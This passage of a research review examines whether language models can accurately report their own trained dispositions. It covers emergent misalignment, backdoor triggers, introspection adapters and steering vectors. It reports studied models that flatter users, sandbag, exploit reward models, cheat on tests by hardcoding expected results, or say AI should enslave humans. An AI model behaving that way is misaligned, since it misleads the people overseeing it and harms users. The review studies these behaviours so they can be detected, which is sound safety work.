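The models made choices and reported weights in separate conversations, so they could not look back at their choices. The original models scored near zero, which also rules out general knowledge about what people like as an explanation. So the fine-tuned models must have learned something about the preferences from the examples and been able to express it in numbers. But their reports were far from precise, since a correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones.

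The researchers did the further training on correct reports for half of the agents and tested the models on the other half. The training also improved reports about 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This transfer is encouraging for Perez and Long's 2023 proposal to train self-reports on questions with known answers. But common sense is no longer ruled out as an explanation for the new agents, because a model that chooses Jean Valjean's cereal from a general idea of his tastes can use the same idea to answer questions about the weights, without observing how it chose.

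Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. The fine-tuning might have taught the models to report the weights as a side effect. Singh and colleagues similarly note that accurate reports may come from retrieving a stored fact about oneself rather than from monitoring the decision. An outsider with the 50 choices could also estimate the weights by regression, so neither this experiment nor the one with risky choices would meet the 2024 definition. The questions also have the model imagine that it is Macbeth, so correct answers show knowledge of what it does when it plays a part, which is not quite the same as knowledge of its own preferences.

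### A self-rating that led to a discovery

Evans had suggested a dataset of insecure code from an earlier Anthropic paper as another test of self-awareness. When the researchers asked a model fine-tuned on it to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. When they asked it to rate its alignment, meaning how well its goals and values fit those of humans, it unexpectedly gave itself 40 out of 100.

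Betley wondered whether the model was really misaligned, since writing bad code didn't seem enough to justify the label. According to Quanta Magazine, his wife and teammate, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, but the model refused. The team then tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored or what the model thought about AI and humans. Some answers recommended taking expired medication or said that AI should enslave humans.

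Evans was sceptical at first, because heavy fine-tuning on a narrow task can break a model, and some of a broken model's random answers will look malicious. The team compared the model with several others, concluded that the effect was real, and named it emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

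In their conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues call the finding "a coincidental discovery" and trace it to *Tell me about yourself*. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans said he knew of no theory that had predicted it. This is a rare case of researchers learning something new from a model's self-report. The low rating doesn't prove that the model had inspected its values. It might have rated itself low only because of the code, and another model that read the dataset might have given it an equally low score. Either way, the self-report was useful because it gave the researchers a reason to investigate.

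### Whether the rating follows a change in behaviour

If a misaligned model's negative description of itself reflects its behavior, that description should become more positive when further training improves the behavior. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They fine-tuned some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code. To reverse the effect, they then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code.

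The researchers measured actual harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts. A model answered each prompt ten times, another model graded the answers, and only the most harmful one counted. The researchers also asked the model in four ways whether it was harmless or harmful. One way was a choice between the two words, and another was a numerical rating. In a third, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one trait. They also asked about its intentions, for example whether it would prefer to reduce harm or to accept it in pursuit of its goals. None of the prompts included examples of the model's behaviour.

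The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original models scored 0.07 on harmfulness.

| | Wrong trivia | After correct trivia | Insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

All three measures rise and fall together. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can usefully supplement testing by asking models about their own safety.

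However, the averages hide a serious failure in the two smaller models. After training on correct trivia, the full-size GPT-4.1 was nearly harmless again, at 0.18, but the overall average of 0.43 implies that mini and nano still scored about 0.55, only about a sixth below their earlier score of about 0.67. Meanwhile, the average self-rating for all three sizes had fallen by more than three quarters. Even if the full-size model had rated itself at zero, the self-ratings of mini and nano could not have averaged more than about 0.21. A developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have concluded that the second round of training had worked.

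It is also unclear whether the misaligned models were describing themselves. A model that has learned to give nasty answers in general may choose "evil" when asked whether it is good or evil, for the same reason that it insults people. The answer would be accurate, but it would be another example of the behaviour rather than a description of it. Asking the model to rate other assistants, as in the questions about Alice, would help to distinguish these possibilities. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning might teach a model to call itself misaligned without any introspective reasoning. They also found that the trivia models appeared most harmful when they had to choose between two words and least harmful when they gave a number.

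### Training models to describe their own weight changes

Self-reports are of limited use to a developer if they depend on the order of the training examples or the format of the question. Two groups have tried to make these reports reliable by training models to give them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds directly on the findings of Binder and colleagues and of Betley and colleagues. Its method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, teaches a model to describe how fine-tuning has changed it.

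The method starts with many fine-tuned versions of one model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the weights of version i as

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ,

where θ₀ stands for the original model's weights and τᵢ for the changes that fine-tuning made. The researchers know what each version learned, because they chose it. They then train a single LoRA, called an adapter, which they can add to any of the versions. The training adjusts the adapter A to minimise

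L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ; θᵢ and A),

which means making each version as likely as possible to answer the question qᵢ ("What topic were you trained on?") with the correct description yᵢ. For the test, they add the same adapter to a version that played no part in this training. If it now describes its own changes correctly, the adapter must have taught it something more general than a list of answers.

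Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tuned versions, each with its own favourite topic and a backdoor. One version turned the conversation to the NBA only if the message began with a code starting with 432. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and kept 100 for the test. Another model scored each guess at the topic from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true one. For Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, the adapter scored 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 1.21, and guessing from its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as an investigator who already knew the code and could trigger the behaviour.

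The method also worked when the backdoor responded to an invisible character instead of a code. In a second test, the team fine-tuned versions of the model on 100 news stories about the same event, and an adapter trained to recover the headline scored 4.22. But each adapter worked only on its own task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, hardly better than no adapter.

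The method also failed to find the secret codes. Goel and colleagues trained adapters for five models to report the three digits, and all five got 0 out of 100 right. They tentatively suggest that finding a trigger may be a harder kind of problem. To report a topic, the model only has to produce some of the behaviour it has learned, but to report a trigger, it has to work backwards from a mechanism that recognises the right input. Similarly, a program can check a password without storing it in a readable form. If this explanation is right, a developer could learn that a model has a hidden behaviour without learning when to expect it.

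### Introspection adapters and hidden behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome the narrowness of these adapters. They used a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and trained 682 versions of it, covering eight kinds of behaviour. Some always chose the cheapest house, some played down fire risks, and some introduced errors when a user asked them to fix spelling. The correct answers were first-person descriptions, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".

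Shenoy and colleagues also added a second stage of training to discourage invented reports. They had the adapter produce several descriptions of each behaviour, used another model to grade them, and then trained the adapter on pairs of descriptions to prefer the more accurate one. They consider the larger model the most important of their improvements.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have harmful behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests, and to deny having them. An AI agent questioned each model with the help of one auditing tool and made ten guesses at its behaviour. The scoring was generous, since one correct guess counted as success. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, a modest lead over the next-best tool, which reached 53%. The best tool that examines a model's internals reached 44%.

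The other tests used models that are quite unlike those in the adapter's training:

- Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With five guesses per model, the method identified the behaviour 57.8% of the time. The reports never mentioned the cipher, only the willingness to comply.
- One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. It admitted to 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the goal that the habits served.
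- Two models came from a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which ten methods had failed to reliably detect sandbagging. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. The reports did not match what these two models actually did.

A single report of sandbagging is weak evidence, because models that did not sandbag sometimes reported it too. If one model in ten sandbags and these rates hold, such a report would be right only about 19% of the time. A developer would have to sample many answers from different models and compare how often they report sandbagging.

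False reports are the method's main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the original model, which had none of the implanted behaviours, it often claimed behaviours from the adapter's training. Adding a large group of harmless role-playing models to the training examples lowered the average rate at which the adapter reported one class of harmful behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. The reports thus reflect the adapter's training as well as the model's behaviour.

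Yet the adapter can sometimes report a behaviour that was present before its own training began. The researchers started with one model that gave Anthropic researchers excessively positive feedback and another that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. Neither model ever reported this behaviour when asked directly. The researchers then trained an adapter for each model, using only other behaviours. With the adapters, the models described the hidden behaviour in 8% and 10% of their answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was introduced later. This matters because developers want to know about everything a model has learned, not only the latest round of fine-tuning.

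Larger models benefited more from the adapter. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of correct reports on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. More varied training also helped, though on AuditBench the benefit levelled off after five kinds of behaviour.

It is unclear whether the model is describing itself or the adapter has become a tool for reading models. *Imprint Reader* (2026) calls this kind of description "weight-update readout", a term that doesn't imply self-knowledge. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter interprets weights or the activations those weights produce. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim to have shown introspection in the sense of Binder and colleagues, and think the adapter mostly brings out an ability the model already has. Their best evidence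 is how little training this takes. On Qwen3-14B, adding one learned vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports, which suggests that the model already had the information in a form it could almost put into words.

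## 2025: What fine-tuning changes inside a model that describes itself

Adding one learned vector to a model can help it report a disposition it already has. In 2025, two groups found that a single vector can also give a model both a disposition and the matching self-description.

*Connecting the Dots* ended in 2024 by proposing that researchers look inside models to see how they learn and represent hidden facts. Its experiments relied mostly on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't let users see the weights. In July 2025, Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues published *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, which looked inside Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with public weights. They reused the Locations and Functions tasks from *Connecting the Dots* and the risky-choice task from Betley and colleagues. They said they did the study because developers need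 to know when out-of-context reasoning happens if they want to predict and control it.

### What a LoRA adapter adds

Part of a neural network's layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W₀. *LoRA* leaves W₀ fixed and adds a second product, so the output becomes

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx.

Training changes only the matrices A and B. The rank r is the number of rows in A and of columns in B, and α is a constant that the experimenter sets. If x and h each have 4,000 entries, W₀ contains 16 million numbers, but A and B together contain 8,000 at rank 1.

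At rank 1, A is a single row of numbers, a, and B is a single column, b. Multiplying a by x gives one number, which then multiplies b. Suppose that a = (1, 2, 0), b = (3, −1) and α/r = 1:

| Input x | a times x | What the adapter adds |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 5) | 4 | (12, −4) |
| (1, 0, 3) | 1 | (3, −1) |
| (−4, 1, 7) | −2 | (−6, 2) |

The adapter can only add a positive or negative multiple of the vector b. A steering vector is simpler still, because the multiple is fixed too. Wang and colleagues used rank 64, at which an adapter can add any combination of 64 vectors, so its additions need not lie along a single direction.

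### One direction for risk

The team first compared adapters in every layer with an adapter in only one. On the risk task, a single adapter at layer 22 worked as well as the full set, and on the other tasks a single adapter worked better. With adapters in every layer, the model could barely describe the function 3x + 2 or identify Tokyo, but with one adapter in a suitable layer it had some success at both. This is probably because a smaller adapter has less room to memorise the training examples.

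They then looked at the vectors the single adapters added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about Nelson chasing the French fleet before Trafalgar, which has nothing to do with bets or cities. They compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all of the 780 pairs scored close to 1 or −1. The adapter could have added 64 different vectors, but it had learned to add roughly one vector in varying amounts.

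To test whether this common direction influenced the answers or was only a side effect, the team extracted it and added it to the original model as a steering vector. On the Functions task, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, though less consistently, and they generalised less well. The team also trained steering vectors from scratch, without an adapter, and these did at least as well as the adapters on every task except the one with a backdoor. A vector trained only to make the model pick risky options also made it describe itself as risky.

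A technique called the logit lens can give a rough idea of what such a vector means. It multiplies the vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each possible next token, and then looks at the tokens with the highest scores. For the vector extracted from the model that had learned to play safe, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", words for reducing in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada and Russian, and the unrelated word "clarinet". Their scores were all between 0.07 and 0.08, so the order means little, but it seems unlikely that so many of the ten would concern caution or reduction by chance.

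Wang and colleagues have what they call a fuzzy hypothesis that the original model already represents the concept, and that many of its circuits use that representation, some to choose between options and others to answer questions. Fine-tuning would then find a vector that activates the concept, and all of those circuits would respond. Steven Byrnes made a similar objection in 2024, that fine-tuning may only connect something new to a concept the model already has.

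In the risk experiment, the model probably didn't work out its self-description by imagining a bet. The team added the trained vector at a single layer, and only at the last token before the answer. The model would therefore have had only the remaining layers at that token to simulate a choice under the vector's influence and then describe it, whereas pushing the answer towards "risky" would take much less computation.

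### Cities, functions and backdoors

The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker on the other tasks. For Locations and Functions, the team added the trained vectors only at the tokens of the codename, such as "City 12345". The vector therefore works more like a definition attached to a name than a general change in the model. The vector extracted from the Tokyo adapter also had no readable meaning, since its top tokens included "teger", "URI" and "engender".

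If fine-tuning simply activates the concept of London, the team could make the vector by hand, averaging the model's activations for "London" over many sentences and subtracting its activations for the codename. This handmade vector worked well in early layers. But in the comparison the team plotted for the Functions task, the trained vectors had little similarity to the handmade ones, or to one another when training started from different random points. Many different vectors can therefore lead the later layers to the same answer, which makes it harder to argue that training had found the model's own representation of the concept.

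The strangest result was in the backdoor task, where adding a fixed vector at the last token of every prompt taught the model to gamble only when the trigger was present. It did so almost perfectly on new examples. The team tentatively suggests that the vector changes the last token's attention queries, which help determine how much information it draws from each earlier token. The last token may then receive a signal from the trigger when there is one, and no signal otherwise. When the team restored the original model's queries at the last token in every layer, the backdoor stopped working.

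But the model could not report the backdoor. When asked whether its behaviour depended on a trigger, it did worse than the original model, whether it was trained with LoRA or with a vector. Betley and colleagues had found a small effect in a larger model, so model size may explain the difference. Naming the trigger is harder still, and *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score zero after ordinary fine-tuning. These failures fit the fuzzy hypothesis. A vector that activates "risk" also helps the model answer questions about risk, but a vector can make the model sensitive to a trigger without activating the concept of having one.

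### Smaller adapters and other behaviours

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (November 2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues cite Wang's study and extend it to two more of the behaviours that Betley and colleagues used: writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model tries to make the user say a particular word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first or letting the user guess what it wants. They used a different model for each behaviour, with between 9 and 32 billion weights.

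The researchers asked the fine-tuned models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and measured the share of answers that matched the trained behaviour.

| Behaviour | Large adapters in every layer | Rank-1 adapter in one layer | Vector extracted from adapter | Vector trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
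| Getting the user to say "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter is enough for accurate self-description of risky choices and insecure code, and nearly enough for the word game. The comparison slightly favours the small adapters, because Bozoukov and colleagues report the best single layer for each behaviour. The vector trained from scratch is better evidence than the extracted one, because a rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of b. A vector extracted from its output therefore has to lie along b, and the success of that vector shows only that the multiple can stay fixed.

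The tables also have no scores for the original models, so the word-game figures are hard to judge. One question asked the model to pick its target word from a list of ten, and another already contained the word "ring".

Bozoukov and colleagues also asked whether the different behaviours share a single representation of self-awareness. They trained separate copies of the 32-billion-weight model on risky choices and insecure code, and compared the resulting vectors. They describe the cosine similarities as near zero, but the values ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Two random vectors with several thousand entries usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so this range is not negligible.

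They then removed from each vector the part it shared with a vector for the other behaviour, and the self-descriptions barely changed. This is unsurprising, since even at a similarity of 0.27 the removal leaves 96% of a vector's length. Swapping the vectors was more informative. With a risk vector, the model described its code as insecure in only 18–22% of answers, and with an insecure-code vector it called itself risk-seeking in 10–11%. These low scores also partly make up for the missing baseline, because they show that an irrelevant vector does not produce the right answers.

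The researchers conclude that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" instead of developing a unified awareness. But we would also expect separate vectors for risk and insecure code if each vector represented the behaviour and not awareness of it. If a model had a general ability to inspect itself, it would have had that ability before the fine-tuning, which would only need to add a behaviour to inspect. The vectors would then still differ because the behaviours do.

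### Why the training data favours a constant push

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found similar constant changes in 33 models fine-tuned from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The two teams were not fully independent, since Neel Nanda supervised Wang's study and advised on this one.

They ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text through each model before and after its fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then amplified this difference by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice now wrote about tripling the risk to make returns. An AI agent that could see such results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91%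 of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Minder and colleagues think the change is a form of overfitting. If every training example involves risk, a model can improve on all of them by representing risk a little more strongly on every prompt. When they removed the change, the three models they tested predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better.

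Their results also suggest that the explanation applies mainly to narrow fine-tuning. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the change considerably, and the broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace. The experiments on self-description used the kind of narrow dataset that encourages a model to learn a constant vector. If a developer's assistant describes itself correctly after years of varied training, that ability may not depend on a single vector at all.

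A constant push also can't easily explain the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues with 100 invented agents, because no concept such as "risk" covers 500 arbitrary preference weights. The model would need at least something tied to each agent's name, like the vectors for cities and functions.

### One cause for the choice and the word

For the risk task, though, the simplest explanation is that fine-tuning keeps the concept of risk active. The active concept makes the model prefer the riskier of two bets, and it also makes the word "risk" more likely when the prompt asks whether the model prefers risk or safety. If so, the model can describe its choices accurately without observing them, because the same concept produces both the choices and the description.

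Betley and colleagues' risk-taking model tended to call Alice a risk-taker too, which fits this explanation because the concept would be active whoever the question is about. Models trained on several characters were able to tell them apart, but this doesn't refute the explanation, because the backdoor experiment showed that even a fixed vector can have effects that depend on the prompt.

A model may know its own dispositions even if its reports don't draw on a record of its behaviour. A disposition is a state that produces behaviour, and the record is only evidence of it. Someone who is afraid of heights can say so without reviewing the times she has avoided them. Her fear causes both the avoidance and the report, and most people would accept that she knows she is afraid. Similarly, if an active concept of risk makes a model gamble, a report caused by that concept comes from the disposition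 itself. It may be a better guide than an inference from past bets, which could be out of date. On this view, knowing one's own dispositions requires only that the same state reliably causes both the behaviour and the report.

This reply is reasonable, but it has to explain the model's description of Alice. If the woman's fear made her call everyone afraid of heights, we would trust her less about herself, even though she happened to be right. The common cause has to specifically affect what the model says about itself, and it has to stay connected to the behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues saw that connection fail in two smaller models, where further training meant to undo the harm improved the models' self-ratings far more than their behaviour.

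A common cause can make self-reports reliably misleading. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared what 11 models said they would do with what they did. It distinguishes common-cause coupling, in which a stable state of the model shapes both report and behaviour, from priming, in which the model acts on an answer it can still see in the conversation. On a test of implicit bias, some relation between report and behaviour survived when the two took place in separate conversations, which suggests a common cause. Within the same conversation, however, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers (a correlation of −0.59). Someone who knew that the relation was reversed could still use the reports to predict behaviour, but taking them at face value would lead to wrong predictions.

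### Separating the choice from the report

To find out whether a model's report depends on its behaviour or only shares a cause with it, researchers would have to change one without the other. They could take a model fine-tuned on risky choices, leave its risk vector active, and intervene later in the network, between the concept and the choice, so that the model picks the safe bet. With the intervention still active, they would ask the model in a new conversation whether it takes risks. It should still call itself a risk-taker if the concept alone drives the report, but cautious if the report depends on what it would now choose. The intervention must not itself make words about caution more likely, and the researchers should ask about Alice as a control.

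Kocielnik, Song and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, published in October 2026 as *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They added steering vectors to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and measured the models' risk-taking in two games and their answers to two questionnaires. The player turns over cards for points until a bad card ends the round in one game, and pumps up a balloon that may burst in the other. They counted a vector as effective if it shifted a measure more than 3.5 standard deviations beyond the average effect of random vectors.

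Vectors made from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of vector, model and questionnaire, but never changed the play in either game. Vectors made from the model's own choices changed its play in all 16 combinations, by a median of 42 standard deviations, but changed the self-reports by a median of only 1.8, no more than a random vector might. Vectors made from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" seemed to change both, but only 32% of their effect on play remained after the researchers removed simple cues from them, such as a preference for larger numbers.

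The two kinds of vector were also nearly perpendicular, so the researchers could combine them freely. By reversing the self-report vector, they could make a model gamble more while claiming to be more cautious, or gamble less while claiming to be bolder. Across the four models, between 69% and 89% of such combinations pushed play and self-report in opposite directions. This should not have happened so often if the self-reports tracked the models' own inclinations.

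These results are evidence against both a common cause and self-monitoring in models without special fine-tuning. They seem to conflict with Wang's finding that a vector trained on choices also changes the self-description. The breadth of the training may explain the difference. Wang's vector had to work in many scenarios, which may have pushed it towards a general concept of risk. The vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues made from a model's choices came from a single game and kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they may have represented something as narrow as turning over more cards. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen a link that is weak in the original model, but they did not run their test on a model fine-tuned in that way.

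## 2025–2026: Repeating the comparison between a model and an outside observer

Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a model can predict its own short answers better than another model can. Several groups have since compared a model with an outside observer on other kinds of facts, with conflicting results.

### Judgments about grammar

Linguists often study grammar by asking people whether a sentence sounds right, on the assumption that the answer reflects the speaker's knowledge of the language. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked whether this method also works for language models. They tested 21 openly available models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights and did not train any of them to report on themselves.

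A model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can measure its preferences without asking. The team used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail that makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". For sentences S₁ and S₂, the model's direct preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

The team measured the stated preference, ΔMeta, by asking questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model uses its own knowledge when it answers, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match another model's.

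The models usually picked the right sentence by either method, but the two measures agreed poorly. On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model.

The outsiders in this study were the other models in the set, and some were near-copies. Several versions of the OLMo model differ only in their random initial weights. A model's statements fitted a near-copy's probabilities about as well as they fitted the model's own. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, and the difference was just 0.03. Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text. Some of those texts were nonsense or random words, so there was no correct answer that all the models might know.

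They concluded that the similarity between two models predicts how well one model's statements fit the other's probabilities, and that a model gets no bonus for being itself. The missing bonus is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Suppose a model's statements did come from its own probabilities, plus some random noise, and correlated with them at r. If its probabilities correlate with another model's at s, its statements should correlate with the other model's probabilities at about

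r × s.

With r = 0.2, the correlation r × s is 0.18 for a near-copy with s = 0.9 and 0.10 for a more distant model with s = 0.5. A model's similarity to itself is s = 1, so the same formula gives its own correlation of 0.2. Even a model that read its own probabilities would therefore show no advantage beyond what similarity predicts.

The stronger evidence against introspection is that the statements fitted unrelated models better than they fitted the model itself, by 0.05, after the team allowed for similarity. The statements must therefore rest partly on something the models share, presumably a general knowledge of English.

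The questions were also about English and did not mention the model. A model could answer them from grammar rules in its training data, without trying to report its own preferences. The nonsense texts partly address this objection, because no rule determines which random word should come next.

Song and colleagues suggest that the 2024 study found an advantage because it trained models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity. They also acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better on their own test.

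### A lighter definition of introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (June 2025), Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind argued that introspection does not require an advantage over outside observers. Under their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped cause the report.

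Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the definition with two examples. In the first, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't read aloud, and they conclude that it was imitating the way human writers describe their work.

The second example is the temperature setting. A model can't have learned its current temperature in training, because the user sets it for each conversation. It also can't copy the answer from human self-descriptions, since people have no such setting. But a higher temperature makes the text more erratic, so a model could infer the setting from what it has just written. When they asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. After they explained that it did and set the temperature low, Gemini correctly judged it "relatively low" because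 its recent responses had been consistent and focused. At a high temperature, Gemini did not answer the same prompt correctly. They then had the model write a sentence about elephants before judging. They count a correct judgment of this kind as minimal introspection.

The best argument for the lightweight definition is that many philosophers and psychologists question whether people observe their own minds directly. On one view, we understand ourselves much as we understand others, by interpreting what we have just done or imagining what we would do. If so, a model that reads its own text and infers what produced it is doing something similar, and a stricter definition would hold models to a standard that people may not meet. The lightweight definition still excludes imitation, as the poem shows, and memorised descriptions. The reports it includes are useful because they change with the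 underlying state, even if somebody else could have made them, just as a patient can help a doctor by mentioning a limp that anyone watching could have seen.

Song, Mahowald and Hu, now joined by Harvey Lederman, replied in August 2025 with a counterexample. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She correctly says that she has a fever, and the fever caused her report through the thermometer, but few people would call this introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, they instead define introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that infers its sampling temperature from its own text doesn't meet this definition, because anyone can make the same inference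 from the text.

They chose this definition for a practical reason. Developers want introspection because it could tell them things they can't find out as easily by other means. Oddly, though, the definition implies that if someone invented an accurate probe for some internal state that took little compute, a model that had been introspecting on that state would no longer be introspecting, even though nothing in the model had changed.

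### Guessing the temperature

The four researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, again without training. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models almost always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting, so they seem to have judged the style the prompt asked for.

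In a second experiment, the models judged whether sentences had been written at a clearly low or clearly high temperature. Some sentences were their own and some were by the other three models. They were no better at judging their own sentences than the others, and no better than chance at judging either group.

The lightweight account requires an accurate report, so these inaccurate reports are a problem for it too. They are less informative about privileged access, because nobody could do the task. Models are also unlikely to have privileged access to their temperature, because the sampling step applies it after the network has computed its scores for the next token, leaving no record of the setting inside the network. The only clue a model has that an outsider lacks is how improbable the chosen words were according to its own probabilities, and if the models used that clue, it did not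 help them.

### Whether a model's own explanations are worth more

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps someone predict its next decision, which is closer to what users want. They used 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, without training them for the task.

Each model made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would judge a similar case that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as

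NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the predictor's accuracy and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of one third. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one would mean that the explanations misled the predictor. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

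Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. The team therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same judgment. The predictors belonged to neither family.

| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
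| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were more useful than an unrelated model's in all five families. The differences were statistically significant but small, since an unrelated model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit.

Some of the advantage may come from reasoning traces. Most of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their explanations can summarise text that the outside explainer never saw. Mayne and colleagues point out that the Gemma 3 models don't produce reasoning traces and still have an advantage, though theirs is the smallest. They take this as evidence of introspection.

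That conclusion is premature. The team randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. When the explanation came first, it was itself written reasoning that could influence the answer, even for Gemma. A model might also show an advantage without observing any decision. If it generally gives age a lot of weight when judging heart disease, it will tend to mention age in its explanation and react to age in the next case. The researchers could test this by asking the model, in a new conversation, what usually indicates heart disease. If that general answer helped the predictor as much as the explanation did, the advantage would come from the model's stable opinions.

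Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to guess wrong.

### Training models to explain their own computations

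The models in these three studies had no special training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions about a target model's internal workings. They used existing research tools to obtain the correct answers. Their main hypothesis was that a model trained to explain itself would do so more accurately than another model trained to explain it.

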